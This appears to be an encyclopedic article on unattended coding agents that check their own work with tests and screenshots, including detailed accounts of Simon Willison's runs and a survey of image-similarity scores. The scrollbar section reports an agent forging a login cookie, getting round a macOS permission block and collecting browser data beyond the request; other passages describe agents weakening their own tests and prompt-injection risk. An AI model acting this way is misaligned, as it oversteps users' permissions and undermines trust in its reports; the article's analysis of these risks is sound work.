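# Coding agents that build their own tests and work towards a visual goal without asking questions

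## How a coding agent checks its own work

A coding agent is a language model that works towards a software goal by repeatedly reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results. Since 2025, people have been able to give such an agent one line of instruction, or a picture of the program they want, and leave it to work alone. The agent writes the program and some tests for it, displays the program, looks at a screenshot, corrects what looks wrong, and eventually reports that the work is finished. Until then, nobody answers questions or approves steps. Researchers are interested in these unattended runs as evidence about planning and self-directed problem solving, while users want to know whether to believe the agent's report.

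### The model and the two harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside an agent harness, a program that gives it tools, passes back the results and manages its memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both agent harnesses. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

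A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as running a command or editing a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model uses tools. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. For example, a tool call might run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of that file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

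The model keeps nothing in memory between queries, so the harness resends the whole conversation every time, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. When the conversation nears the model's size limit, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. On a long run, those may include details of what the user wanted.

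The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. The message may report success or ask the user to clarify what they want. In either case, the harness returns control to the user, and this basic mechanism doesn't test whether a report of success is true.

A test harness is the code and tools that run a piece of software and check what it does. A script that opens a web page, presses a button and compares the outcome with the expected one is a small test harness. The term is easily confused with "agent harness", especially because some writers, including Sebastian Raschka in *Components of A Coding Agent*, call an agent harness for software work a "coding harness". A coding agent can write its own test harness with the same tools it uses to write the program.

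### Looking at the result

Tests that check only text miss many failures, including obvious ones. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison lists familiar cases in which every test passes but the server crashes on startup or a crucial button never appears. To catch the missing button, an agent needs to look at the page in a browser.

The usual tool is Playwright, an open-source library from Microsoft that lets a program open pages in a real browser, click, type and scroll. The browser can run "headless", which means it lays out the page as usual but opens no window. A short example script in the documentation for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, reads a page's title this way, and one more line would take a screenshot. According to Playwright's *Screenshots*, a script can save the image to a file or pass it to another program for pixel-by-pixel comparison. The agent harness can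 also put the image into the prompt, where it becomes tokens, the same small units that the model's text is split into.

Besides screenshots, Playwright offers agents an accessibility snapshot, a text outline of the page's elements. Playwright's *Screenshots & PDF* recommends the outline for reading text and operating controls, and the screenshot for checking layout and charts. An agent that works only from the outline can confirm that a button exists without detecting that a banner covers it.

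Screenshots can also miss problems. They show only the part of the page that fits in the window, unless the script asks for the full page. The headless browser may also differ from the one people use. In *How to Run Tests in Playwright Headless Chrome?*, Sourabh G notes that Playwright may run its own bundled Chromium instead of the installed Chrome, and advises checking important features in real browsers too. The article is on the site of BrowserStack, which has an interest in this advice because it sells access to real browsers, but the two programs do differ.

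### The visual feedback loop in symbols

Suppose the target *x* is a picture of a login page. The agent studies it and writes a first version of the code, *c*₀. Each round *t* then goes as follows.

1. The browser displays the code as an image: *v*ₜ = *R*(*c*ₜ), where *R* stands for everything the browser does to turn code into a picture.
2. The agent, or a tool that it runs, compares the image with the target: *e*ₜ = *E*(*v*ₜ, *x*). The result *e*ₜ may be a number, a verdict of pass or fail, or a remark such as "the button sits too low".
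3. The model revises the code in the light of the comparison: *c*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*c*ₜ, *v*ₜ, *x*, *e*ₜ).

The loop can end in three ways. The comparison may be good enough, for instance because a measured distance *d*(*v*ₜ, *x*) has fallen below a threshold ε. The agent may declare itself done. Or the budget of rounds, time or money may run out. Only the threshold limits the measured distance between the result and the target, since an agent can declare itself done at any distance from *x*.

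In its training material, Anthropic describes the same cycle as implement, screenshot, compare and adjust. It considers two or three rounds normal and expects each to improve the result, but improvement isn't guaranteed. A revision that moves a button into place may push a heading out of place, so an agent that submits its latest version instead of its best can deliver a worse result than its first version.

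*R* also has limits. *R*(*c*) does not exist if the code fails to run, so the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) separates executability (whether the generated code runs and displays without errors) from fidelity (whether the result resembles the original). Even when the code runs, *v* is only one view of the program, at one window size and one moment. Two screenshots of a login page can match perfectly even if the page mishandles a wrong password.

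### Three kinds of goal

The symbol *x* is best suited to the goal of matching a given picture exactly. The agent already has the right answer, so it only has to measure how far its output is from that picture. Researchers have devised several similarity scores for this.

A request to fix a visible fault comes without such a picture. For example, a user reports that the menu covers the heading on a phone, and would accept any page where it no longer does. The check is then a yes-or-no test *F*, with *F*(*v*₀) = 1 because the fault is there at the start, and the agent has to reach a version with *F*(*v*) = 0. Unlike with the other goals, the agent can first run its test on the broken page to see whether it detects the fault. However, deleting the menu would also give *F*(*v*) = 0, so passing the test doesn't prove that the agent has fixed the page properly.

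The instruction "Make something that looks good" gives the agent neither a picture to match nor a fault to fix. Success depends on the user's opinion, *u*(*v*), which the agent cannot compute, so it has to work towards its own estimate of *u*.

Evidence from Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design2Code*, suggests that copying a design closely and producing a good design are different goals. They showed people 100 real web pages next to copies that the model GPT-4V had made from screenshots. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges found 49% of the copies close enough to replace the original, but thought the copy was better designed than the original in 64% of cases. At least 15 of the 100 copies were therefore judged better designed than the original but not close enough to replace it. An agent that treated the two goals as the same would have misjudged its work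 on all of them.

### The test oracle problem

A test needs a correct answer to compare with the program's output. Suppose a program should square its input. A test can give it 3 and expect 9, which we know from arithmetic, independently of the program. But if the tester runs the program, sees it print 8, and records 8 as the expected answer, the test will pass and show only that the program still does what it did before.

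Software engineers call the source of the right answer a test oracle, a term that William Howden introduced in 1978, and the difficulty of finding one is the test oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give it a formal shape. Let *a* be a record of something done to a program together with the program's response. An oracle *D* accepts or rejects *a*. Behind it stands an ideal oracle *G*, the ground truth, which is always right and which, outside trivial cases, nobody has. Two properties tie *D* to *G*:

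- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that whatever passes is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that whatever is correct passes.

Oracles cannot in general have both properties. Cem Kaner therefore concludes in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that oracles are heuristics, useful aids that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

A check is unsound if it accepts wrong work (a false acceptance) and incomplete if it rejects correct work (a false rejection). When an agent revises its work until the check passes, a false rejection leads to another round, which wastes money and may damage good code. A false acceptance ends the run with the work still wrong. Each extra round also gives an unsound check another chance to accept something wrong, because the agent is in effect searching for anything the check will accept.

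Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on test oracles, from 1978 to 2012, by where the oracle (the means of deciding whether a program's output is correct) comes from. Formal specifications accounted for 317 of them. Another 245 derived the oracle from other artefacts, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 relied on obvious signs of failure, such as a crash. Only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge. For a coding agent, a target picture works like a partial specification that can be used to check layout but not behaviour. An error message in the browser is an obvious sign of failure. Deciding whether a page "looks good" falls into the last category, where a person has to judge.

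### Who sets the goal, the check and the stopping rule

A user who supplies the picture, the comparison and the threshold has defined "finished" before the agent starts. Often, though, the user supplies only the goal. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Best practices*, "Claude stops when the work looks done", and without a check it can run, it has no other signal that the work is finished.

An agent can write the missing check itself. Such checks catch crashes, typing errors and misplaced buttons, but they are weak at catching the agent's own misunderstandings. For example, if the picture of a login page includes a small link for forgotten passwords and the model overlooks it, the model writes a page without the link and a test that does not look for it. The test passes because it is based on the same reading of the picture as the page, so the pass is very weak evidence that the reading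 was right.

An agent that controls its own tests can also weaken them by editing them when the code fails. Anthropic's training material recommends having the agent write a test that reproduces the bug, confirming that the test fails for the expected reason, saving it, and blocking all edits to test files during the repair. Anthropic calls a test that passes under these conditions proof that the bug is gone. This slightly overstates the result, since the test proves the fix only for the case it covers, but writing the test before the repair does make it somewhat independent of the repair.

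The decision about when a coding agent stops can be reassigned separately from the task of checking its work. Claude Code has several ways to do this, which differ mainly in what the judge making that decision can see.

| Arrangement | Who or what allows the agent to stop | What the judge goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | The working model | Whatever it chose to look at or run |
| `/goal` command | A separate, smaller model, after every turn | The user's written condition and the conversation so far |
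| Stop hook | A script | The result of the script |
| Second reviewer | A fresh copy of the model | The changed code and the stated criteria |

With the `/goal` command, a separate evaluator, rather than the model that did the work, decides whether the goal has been met. According to Anthropic's documentation, the evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the working agent has brought up in the conversation. If the agent's tests check too little but all pass, the evaluator accepts the result. A script isn't limited to the conversation, but it is only as good as the check it contains, and after eight consecutive refusals Claude Code overrides it and lets the turn end. The fresh reviewer, by contrast, tends to find problems that don't matter. Anthropic cautions that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, which makes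 it an incomplete oracle in the terms of Barr and colleagues.

### From one pass to designed loops

Programs that turned pictures into code came well before agents, but they did not check how the result looked. *pix2code* (Beltramelli, 2017) trained a neural network on 1,500 artificial screenshots for each of three platforms (iOS, Android and the web), each paired with a description in a simple layout language. Given a new screenshot, the network generated a description one symbol at a time, and an ordinary compiler turned that into an interface. It got about 77% of the symbols right for the two phone systems and 88% for the web. The layout language left out the wording of labels, and the network made only one attempt at each screenshot.

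By 2024 general-purpose models could attempt to reproduce real web pages, and Si and colleagues collected 484 pages to test them. They also tried one round of the visual feedback loop, giving each model the target, a screenshot of its first attempt and the code behind it, and asking for a closer match. Two models improved slightly. GPT-4V's score for reproducing the elements of the page rose from 87.6 to 88.8 out of 100, and Claude 3 Opus's rose from 89.8 to 90.3. Several small open models got worse, and one dropped from 66.1 to 30.1. The models could barely use visual feedback to improve their work, and they had no way to open the page themselves or check their revisions.

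The other precursor is the agent that runs the code it writes. Sean Goedecke recalls trying to build one on GPT-3 in 2023, before models had tool calls, by asking the model to write its requests in a fixed format and extracting them from the text. Models and harnesses then improved. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex command-line program that April. In September, *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) described a new skill of reducing a problem to a clear goal and a set of tools that an agent can use to work towards it by trial and error. Willison thought this suited problems with clear success criteria, and noted that all his examples involved automated tests.

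The idea became known as loop engineering in June 2026. In *Loop Engineering*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent", and quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying "My job is to write loops". Osmani said he was somewhat sceptical and warned about the cost. Later that month, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) described how a user can hand over first the check, then the stopping condition, then the trigger that starts the work, and finally the prompt. At that last stage, a schedule or an event starts the agent, and no person is present when it decides that it has finished.

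## Single runs recorded in detail

The fullest public accounts of unattended runs come from programmers who published a record of the agent's work along with the finished program. Simon Willison published two such accounts in the summer of 2026, both with transcripts. In one, an agent tracked down a small display fault, and in the other it built a whole game. The public record of a third run, by the developer Justin Schroeder, is little more than a photograph and one sentence.

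### A scrollbar that appeared only in Safari

*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a bug that Willison ran into in June 2026 while working on Datasette Agent, which lets people ask a language model questions about their data. An empty text box in one of its dialogs had a thick horizontal scrollbar along the bottom, although there was nothing to scroll. He gave a screenshot to Claude Code, running Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, and told it to "Look at dependencies to help figure out why there is a horizontal scrollbar here". (Dependencies are the other software packages that a program relies on.) He then left to deal with something at home. When he came back a few minutes later, the agent was opening browser windows on his screen.

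Willison's instruction asked for an explanation and did not mention browsers or a repair. The agent decided that it needed to see the fault happen. It worked out how to start the application on his machine, inventing values for some settings the program expected. Reaching the dialog also required a GitHub login. According to *Real-browser testing tricks on macOS* (simonw, 2026), the agent started the server with a secret key it had chosen, then used the application's own signing function to make a valid login cookie for a user called "root". Willison later had the agent write this account of its methods, and he published it under his GitHub username.

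Next, the agent opened the page in Chrome through Playwright. Macs normally hide scrollbars, which can also hide a scrollbar fault, so the agent turned on permanent scrollbars for the test copy of Chrome and turned them off again later. The fault did not appear in Chrome, or in Playwright's versions of Firefox and WebKit (Safari's engine).

These failures mattered because the agent needed a test that detected the fault on the broken page (*F*(*v*₀) = 1 in the earlier notation), and all three automated browsers gave 0. If the agent had changed the code first and tested it only in these browsers, any change would have passed. Instead, it worked out that Willison's default browser was Safari and switched to the browsers installed on his machine. The write-up calls the failure to reproduce the fault "itself the clue" that the problem was specific to the real Safari.

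The agent then wrote a scratch page containing four text boxes. One had the same styling as the faulty box, one added a rule to hide horizontal overflow, one removed the resize handle, and one had no special styling. The agent could compare the four in a real browser without running the application.

The agent needed a picture of a real browser window to look at the scratch page, and Playwright could not provide one. The agent first tried Apple's scripting tool, but macOS blocked this because the tool lacked permission to control other programs. It then found a Python library that lists the windows on the screen, picked out the Safari window with "textarea" in its title, and passed that window's number to the Mac's own screenshot command. This needed only permission to record the screen, which the terminal already had.

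The real dialog opens only when someone clicks or presses the "/" key, and the agent could do neither in Safari, so it added a short script to the page that simulated the key press 1.2 seconds after the page loaded. Willison describes this as editing the application's own templates (the files used to build its pages), but according to the write-up, the agent edited a throwaway copy and left the project files alone.

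A screenshot could show the scrollbar but not what caused it. To get measurements from inside the page, the agent wrote a small web server and added another script that sent the measurements to it. The server saved them in a file that the agent could read. They included the width of the text box's contents, *s*, and the width of its visible area, *w*. The contents overflow when *s* > *w*.

The script changed one thing at a time and measured again after each change. Removing the grey hint text ("Ask a question about your data...") reduced *s* from 648 pixels to 566. A browser never reports a content width smaller than the visible width, so *w* was at most 566, and the hint must have overflowed by at least 82 pixels. The script also put the hint back, removed the resize handle, hid the overflow and entered some text. This small controlled experiment identified the hint as the cause more convincingly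 than reading the code could have.

Finally, the agent tried a fix in its modified page, confirmed that it worked and reported back. The fix was two lines of CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The session produced 68,606 tokens of output and would have cost about $12.11 at list prices, but Willison was paying a monthly subscription.

### Two models and a disputed fix

After working out these techniques, Claude Fable 5 hit what Willison calls "some invisible guardrail", and the session switched to Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Opus had the full transcript and used the same methods to find and test the fix. It also wrote the account of the session, including the parts Fable had carried out. The run therefore shows what two models and a harness did together.

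Willison did not find out what triggered the switch. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), he describes Fable 5 as a model that actively blocked security work. Making a login cookie and collecting data from someone's browser can both look like an attack, so one of these steps may have set off the safeguard, but this is a guess.

Some readers thought the fix was poor because it hid the scrollbar, in two separate places in the code, without dealing with the cause. One argued that a good programmer would have asked what an empty text box could contain that overflows. The agent had answered that question, since its measurements pointed to the hint text. But neither Willison's post nor the write-up explains why Safari laid out the hint too wide, and the fix did not require knowing the reason.

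The agent's check could not settle this dispute, because it tested whether the scrollbar was gone, and both a thorough repair and a cover-up would pass. Deciding whether the cover-up was good enough requires judging the code and how easy it will be to maintain, which a screenshot or a width in pixels does not show. Many programmers would accept a cover-up for a stray scrollbar.

Readers also objected to the cost. One said that any competent junior web developer would have known which rule to try, and would have found where to put it using the browser's inspector and a text search of the code. That is plausible, though nobody tested it. Willison replied that he had learned several useful techniques from watching the agent, but conceded that he had learned more about the agent than about the bug.

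### The warning about sandboxes

The run both impressed and alarmed Willison. He had let the agent work directly on his own computer instead of in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and connections it has been given. He warns that agents running this way "can do anything you can do by typing commands into a terminal".

Willison's main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as code or a bug discussion. An agent that followed them could send private data to the attacker. He thinks Fable is arguably better than earlier models at spotting malicious instructions, but could do far more damage if some got through. He calls running agents without a sandbox his top contender for a "Challenger disaster" in AI. The comparison comes from the security researcher Johann Rehberger and refers to the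 way people get used to a risk when nothing has gone wrong so far.

The scrollbar session gives this warning some support. The agent listed the windows open on Willison's screen, took screenshots of some, made itself a login and set up a server to receive data from his browser. When macOS blocked one way of getting at a window, the agent found another. No attacker was involved, and every step served the task. The write-up uses "exfiltrate", the security term for smuggling data out, for the step that collected the measurements. It also describes everything as reversible and lists the servers to stop, the settings to restore and the temporary files to delete.

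However, a sandbox could have kept the agent from seeing the fault, which appeared only in the real Safari. Many sandboxes run Linux, and Apple makes no version of Safari for Linux. An agent confined to one of these would have had only automated browsers, in which the page looked fine. Users who want both safety and a reliable check for this kind of fault would need to give the agent a separate Mac, or a virtual one, with nothing private on it.

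### A game with no questions allowed

Willison's other run began with a much vaguer goal. In 2022 he had asked GPT-3 to describe a computer game about a team of raccoons who go on heists, and the image generator DALL-E to draw a screenshot of it. In August 2026 he gave the description and the image to Fable 5 and told it to build the game (*One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, Willison, 2026). This time he used the web version of Claude Code and did everything from his phone.

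The prompt called for a 3D game that ran in a browser and worked well on phones. The agent could use an OpenAI image model to make textures for the 3D objects, and it had to save its work often and keep notes. Willison wrote, "Work independently - do not ask me to make any further design decisions." He added that the game should be fun, a little surprising and visually pleasing, with the right atmosphere for a raccoon heist.

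The attempts to rebuild the 1996 Space Jam website had a screenshot to match. In this run, the DALL-E image only suggested a mood, and the agent decided nearly everything else. It decided that the player would be a single raccoon collecting coins, jewels and doughnuts in a suburban street at night, avoiding guards with torches, and carrying the loot back to a dumpster. Each night would be harder than the last. The agent also chose the Three.js library (which draws 3D graphics in a browser), composed the music in code and wrote the prompts for the image model.

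Once the agent had built a basic version, it opened the game in Chromium through Playwright and took screenshots at desktop and phone widths. The raccoon was invisible at phone width, and the agent fixed this. It later added a guard dog that tracks the player by smell, and wrote a test for it using controls that it had built into the game for this purpose. The test placed the raccoon near the dog, waited two seconds, recorded the state of the game, waited three more seconds and took a screenshot. In the screenshot, the raccoon and the dog overlap beneath a message saying that the guard caught the raccoon. According to the agent's notes, the game now has separate messages for the guard, the dog and the headlights of a police car, so the agent may have spotted the mistake in the screenshot, although Willison does not say so.

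The agent's final report described two bugs that its tests had caught. One made the game appear at twice its proper width and height on phones. Phone screens pack several physical pixels into each unit of page layout, and the number of pixels along each side of a unit is the device pixel ratio, *r*. To fill a space *w* units wide, Three.js draws an image *rw* pixels wide and adds a styling rule that sets its displayed width to *w* units. The agent's code had accidentally erased that rule, so the browser displayed the image *rw* units wide, which is twice the correct width when *r* = 2. The bug had no visible effect on the simulated desktop screen, where *r* was 1.

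More tests at *r* = 1 would not have revealed this bug. As with the scrollbar, the agent had to change the test conditions to find it. The bug may also explain the invisible raccoon, because doubling a picture's size from its top left corner moves whatever was in the middle to the edge of the screen.

The other bug stopped players from reaching the next night. The title screen had a layer of stars that covered the whole screen, and the star rating shown after a win used the same name in the code. The rating inherited the full-screen size, so it blocked every tap on the "next night" button underneath. This would have been easy to miss in a screenshot, so the agent needed a test that played past the first win.

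The agent then said the game was "built, tested, and pushed" (uploaded). It said it had verified everything with automated playthroughs on a desktop screen and on a phone in portrait and landscape, listing what it had tested: picking up loot, banking it, being chased and caught, reaching dawn, moving to the next night, and losing and retrying. Willison found that the game worked, including on his phone.

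He also found problems that the agent had missed. It had generated a title screen picture of a masked raccoon with a gold coin and called it "gorgeous", but on a desktop screen the page cropped the picture to its top third, which left out the raccoon. The agent had evidently judged the picture by itself and either had not noticed how it looked on the page or had not minded. A metal texture for the dustbin also seemed to be applied slightly incorrectly.

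The more serious problem was that the game was very easy and rather boring. Willison called it "mediocre" as a finished project, though very impressive as a starting point from a single prompt. Each night lasted a fixed time, so a player who had collected everything could only wait for dawn. The agent's tests were badly suited to detecting this. A test that moves the raccoon straight to the dog can show that the dog gives chase, but it skips the minutes of play in which a person would get bored. Willison had asked for a fun game, but the final report covered what the tests could establish, which did not include whether the game was fun.

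The game also had no teamwork. The player's two fellow raccoons stood beside the dumpster as decoration, although the 2022 description was about "you and your team of thieving raccoons". The ban on questions cannot explain this, because the agent already had that description. It tested the game thoroughly, but none of its tests checked whether the game matched the request. This weakness is to be expected when the same model interprets the request and writes the tests.

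### The same prompt with another agent

Two days later Willison gave the same prompt to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode that relies heavily on sub-agents (copies of the model that work on parts of the job). Willison called the result "a much better game". The player enters a museum, rescues two captured raccoons, and stacks all three to steal a golden sardine from its case. This agent followed the description in making the game about a team. Its game also had a bug on delivery, so the agent's own checks were incomplete too.

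The comparison does not show that one model is better than the other at such work, because the two runs also differed in the harness and the use of sub-agents, and there was only one run of each. Willison was the only judge, and he knew which agent had made which game. By November he also thought less of the better game, which he described in his later account as "still pretty dull after the first 90 seconds of play".

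In August Willison had concluded that only humans could still design enjoyable games, but two months later he had changed his mind. He told a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, that a strategy game it was working on should be "a LOT more fun". The agent spent 12 hours playtesting new features and adjusting the balance, and Willison found the result deeply entertaining.

Some of the credit may belong to the longer testing, which was closer to what a player does than jumping a raccoon across the map. But Willison had also told the agent that the game was dull, which was information it did not have in August. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) also describes a spot-the-difference game about trees that Opus 5.5 made without such feedback, from a single prompt in an ordinary chat. Willison found it "genuinely delightful". The dullness of the raccoon game was therefore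 a temporary limitation of the agents he tried that summer. These are still one person's opinions of games he commissioned, and he says he has not made an exhaustive study.

### A laptop watching itself in a mirror

In both of Willison's runs the agent looked at images that software had produced, whereas Schroeder's agent looked at the screen itself. On 9 September 2026 Schroeder posted a photograph of a MacBook facing a mirror and explained that the computer was using its webcam to watch its own screen while improving support for AMD Radeon graphics chips in Omarchy, a version of the Linux operating system.

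A camera can reveal faults that a screenshot cannot. A screenshot normally copies the picture from the computer's memory. The graphics hardware then turns that picture into a signal for the screen. If the driver, the software that controls the graphics chip, gets this step wrong, the screen may be black or show the wrong colours while the screenshot looks perfect. A short blog post, *MacBook looking at itself in a mirror to self-improve*, quotes this explanation from the chatbot Grok. A chatbot's reply is weak evidence of Schroeder's reasons, but the technical point is sound.

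If *v* is the picture in memory, the user sees *H*(*v*), where *H* stands for the display hardware and the driver settings that control it. A screenshot gives the agent only *v*, so the agent cannot use it to detect a fault in *H*. The webcam gives the agent a photograph of *H*(*v*), but a poor one, reversed by the mirror and affected by glare and room lighting. The photograph should be enough to recognise a black screen. It would be much less reliable for detecting a slight colour error, which might come from the driver, the mirror or the camera.

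Much about this run remains unclear, including whether the mirror was Schroeder's idea or the agent's, and whether the driver got any better. Press coverage filled some of the gaps with guesses. Tom's Hardware's *Old MacBook uses a mirror, webcam, and AI agent*, published the day after the post, says it is assuming that the laptop ran an agent like Claude Code, and infers from the AMD chip that it was an older Intel model. Five days later, the technology site TechRadar published Udinmwen (2026) under the headline *An AI agent now checks its own driver code*, and the page's web address added "without a programmer in the loop". Schroeder's sentence does not include that claim, and he was at least close enough to take the photograph.

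Willison later tried something similar with sound. He gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, where something kept beeping. He reported that the agent located the source to within about 40 centimetres. Willison chose the sensors, and the agent worked out how to use them. He could also easily check the answer without trusting the agent, by looking for the thing that was beeping.

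### What a single run can establish

One well-documented run is enough to show that a behaviour occurs. Willison's transcripts show that a coding agent can, without being told to, build its own way to capture images of a browser window or write a test that finds a bug in its own game. The runs took place in mid-2026 and used models that Anthropic has since replaced. Schroeder's post supports a weaker claim, that somebody set up a visual feedback loop through a mirror.

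A single run says very little about how often the behaviour occurs. Even if Willison had picked the scrollbar task at random, one success in one attempt would be unsurprising for an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten, and perfectly possible for one that succeeds one time in five. And people do not pick the runs they write about at random. Suppose that an agent does something remarkable in a fraction *p* of runs, and that *N* people each try it once. The chance that at least one of them has a remarkable story to tell is

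1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a thousand and *N* is 5,000, this is more than 99%. Readers would almost certainly hear of such a case, though any one user would almost certainly not see it. Willison is a better source than this calculation suggests, because he uses these agents constantly and also reports disappointing results, including the raccoon game. But he still chooses what to write up, and he wrote about the scrollbar session because it surprised him.

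Single runs also lack a baseline. Willison presented persistence as characteristic of Fable, but at least one reader had already found earlier models quite proactive and had built a similar screenshot routine with them. Nobody gave the scrollbar task to an older model, or to Fable without the ability to run a browser. The agent may have been able to find the same two lines by reading the CSS, in which case the scratch page, the window screenshots and the measurement server added little except cost. Finding out would require attempting each of many tasks with and without such tools, as researchers have since done in experiments on tools that agents make for themselves.

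## Measuring how close a page is to a picture

An agent trying to match a picture needs to measure the distance *d*(*v*, *x*) between its latest screenshot and the target, and researchers need a similar measure to grade the agent's copy. No single score is good enough, so researchers tend to use several. *Vision-as-a-Tool* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports nine for each set of copied web pages. Whatever a score leaves out becomes a bigger problem when an agent is trying to improve that score.

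### Counting pixels

The simplest score is the share of pixels that differ. Suppose the target is a white page of 100 by 100 pixels with a black square of 20 by 20. If the agent draws the square 5 pixels too far to the right, a 100-pixel strip on the right is black when it should be white, and a strip of the same size on the left is white when it should be black, so 200 of the 10,000 pixels differ, or 2%. Leaving the square out makes 400 pixels differ (4%). Drawing it 20 pixels too far to the right makes 800 differ (8%), because the square misses its proper place and covers an area that should be white.

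A sideways shift of *k* pixels changes 40*k* pixels, up to 800. Once the square is more than 10 pixels out of place, an agent that follows this score can improve its score by deleting the square. The agent would then reject any attempt to put the square back unless it landed within 10 pixels of the right spot. Moving a square from 60 pixels away to 30 doesn't change the score, since 800 pixels are wrong in both positions.

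Mean squared error (MSE) takes account of how wrong each pixel is:

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*v*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

Here *i* runs over every pixel and colour channel, *n* is the number of values compared, and brightness goes from 0 to 1. In the example above, every wrong pixel is wrong by 1, so MSE gives the same results as counting (0.02, 0.04 and 0.08) and the same reason to delete the square. The two scores differ when the errors are faint. If the copy is perfect except that its white is 1% too dark, 96% of the pixels are wrong, but MSE is only about 0.0001.

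Neither score accounts for which page element a pixel belongs to. A missing "Pay" button may change fewer pixels than a paragraph that sits slightly too low. Both scores also need images of equal size. *1D-Bench* (2026) shrinks the two images to the smaller width and the smaller height before comparing them, which can partly hide that a page is too long.

Comparing outlines is one way to allow for small shifts. Yang and colleagues extract the edges from both images and count an edge as matched if the other image has one nearby. This score ignores colour, so a red button can match a blue one of the same shape.

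### Comparing structure

Structural similarity (SSIM) measures whether two images are light and dark in the same places. With mean brightness *μ*, variance *σ*² and covariance *σ*ᵥₓ, the formula is

SSIM = [(2*μ*ᵥ*μ*ₓ + *C*₁)(2*σ*ᵥₓ + *C*₂)] / [(*μ*ᵥ² + *μ*ₓ² + *C*₁)(*σ*ᵥ² + *σ*ₓ² + *C*₂)]

The small constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical images score 1.

SSIM, calculated with the usual constants over the whole example page as one region, is 0.49 for a square 10 pixels out of place and 0.02 for a blank page, where the square is missing. Pixel counting scores these two pages equally. SSIM no longer favours the misplaced square once it stops overlapping its proper place. At 20 pixels the score is −0.03, slightly worse than for the blank page.

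Researchers more often compute SSIM in small windows and average the results. On a mostly empty page, most windows contain only background and score 1. With windows 7 pixels wide, the example page would score about 0.92 even without its square. Yang and colleagues report both versions. When Claude Opus 4.8 copied 3D objects without extra visual tools, its results averaged 0.87 in windows and 0.46 over the whole image. Plain background around the objects probably explains much of the difference.

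### Scores from neural networks

Learned perceptual distance (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network that was built to recognise objects, and compares the network's internal responses at several layers. Its designers fitted the weight of each response to people's judgements of which images look alike. Differences that people barely notice add little to the distance, but the measure doesn't account for what a page is for, and a single distance doesn't show the agent which element to fix.

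Other networks turn each image into one long list of numbers, called an embedding. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

*UICopilot* (2025) explains that the network CLIP learned its embeddings from millions of images paired with text, so images with similar content have embeddings that are close together. DINO learned from images alone.

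CLIP similarity depends heavily on how researchers prepare the images. Si and colleagues squeeze each screenshot into a square and paint over all the text before computing it, so their version ignores the wording and proportions of the page. Idefics2-8B, a small open model, scored 12.3 out of 100 for reproducing the elements of the page and 22.6 for text after trying to revise its own pages, but 78.4 for CLIP similarity. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, scored 93.0, 98.2 and 90.4 on the same measures. CLIP similarity ranked the two models correctly but separated them by only 12 points, even though Idefics2-8B's copies were nearly useless.

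DINO similarity can also give flawed copies too high a score. *Visual-ERM* (2026) shows a copied chart that scored above 0.99 despite errors in its colour scale, bubble positions and vertical axis. The same work trained a model to copy charts using such scores as the reward. The scores rose quickly and then levelled off, but the charts did not improve. To fix this, *Visual-ERM* proposes its own scoring model, which lists individual errors instead of giving a single number.

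A general-purpose model can also act as the judge. *UI2Code^N* (2025) has OpenAI's o4-mini rate the similarity of two screenshots from 0 to 100 and counts any rating above 80 as a success. Such a judge can explain its rating, but it can miss differences, and a page rated above 80 can still have visible faults.

### Matching the parts of a page

The remaining approach compares pages element by element. Si and colleagues run a text detector on both screenshots to find blocks of text, then pair up the blocks whose wording is most alike. They compute four scores:

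- Block-match is the area of all paired blocks divided by the area of all blocks in both images. Missing and invented blocks both lower it.
- Text similarity is twice the number of characters the paired blocks share, divided by the total number of characters in the two.
- Position similarity is 1 − max(|Δ*x*|, |Δ*y*|), where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances between the centres of the two blocks, as fractions of the page's width and height.
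- Colour similarity compares the colours of the text, using a standard formula for how different two colours look to people.

If the black square in the example counts as a block, these scores rank the faulty pages very differently from the pixel count:

| Fault | Pixels that differ | SSIM (whole page) | Block-match | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 5 pixels out of place | 2% | 0.74 | 1 | 0.95 |
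| Square 10 pixels out of place | 4% | 0.49 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Square missing | 4% | 0.02 | 0 | no pair |
| Square 20 pixels out of place | 8% | −0.03 | 1 | 0.80 |

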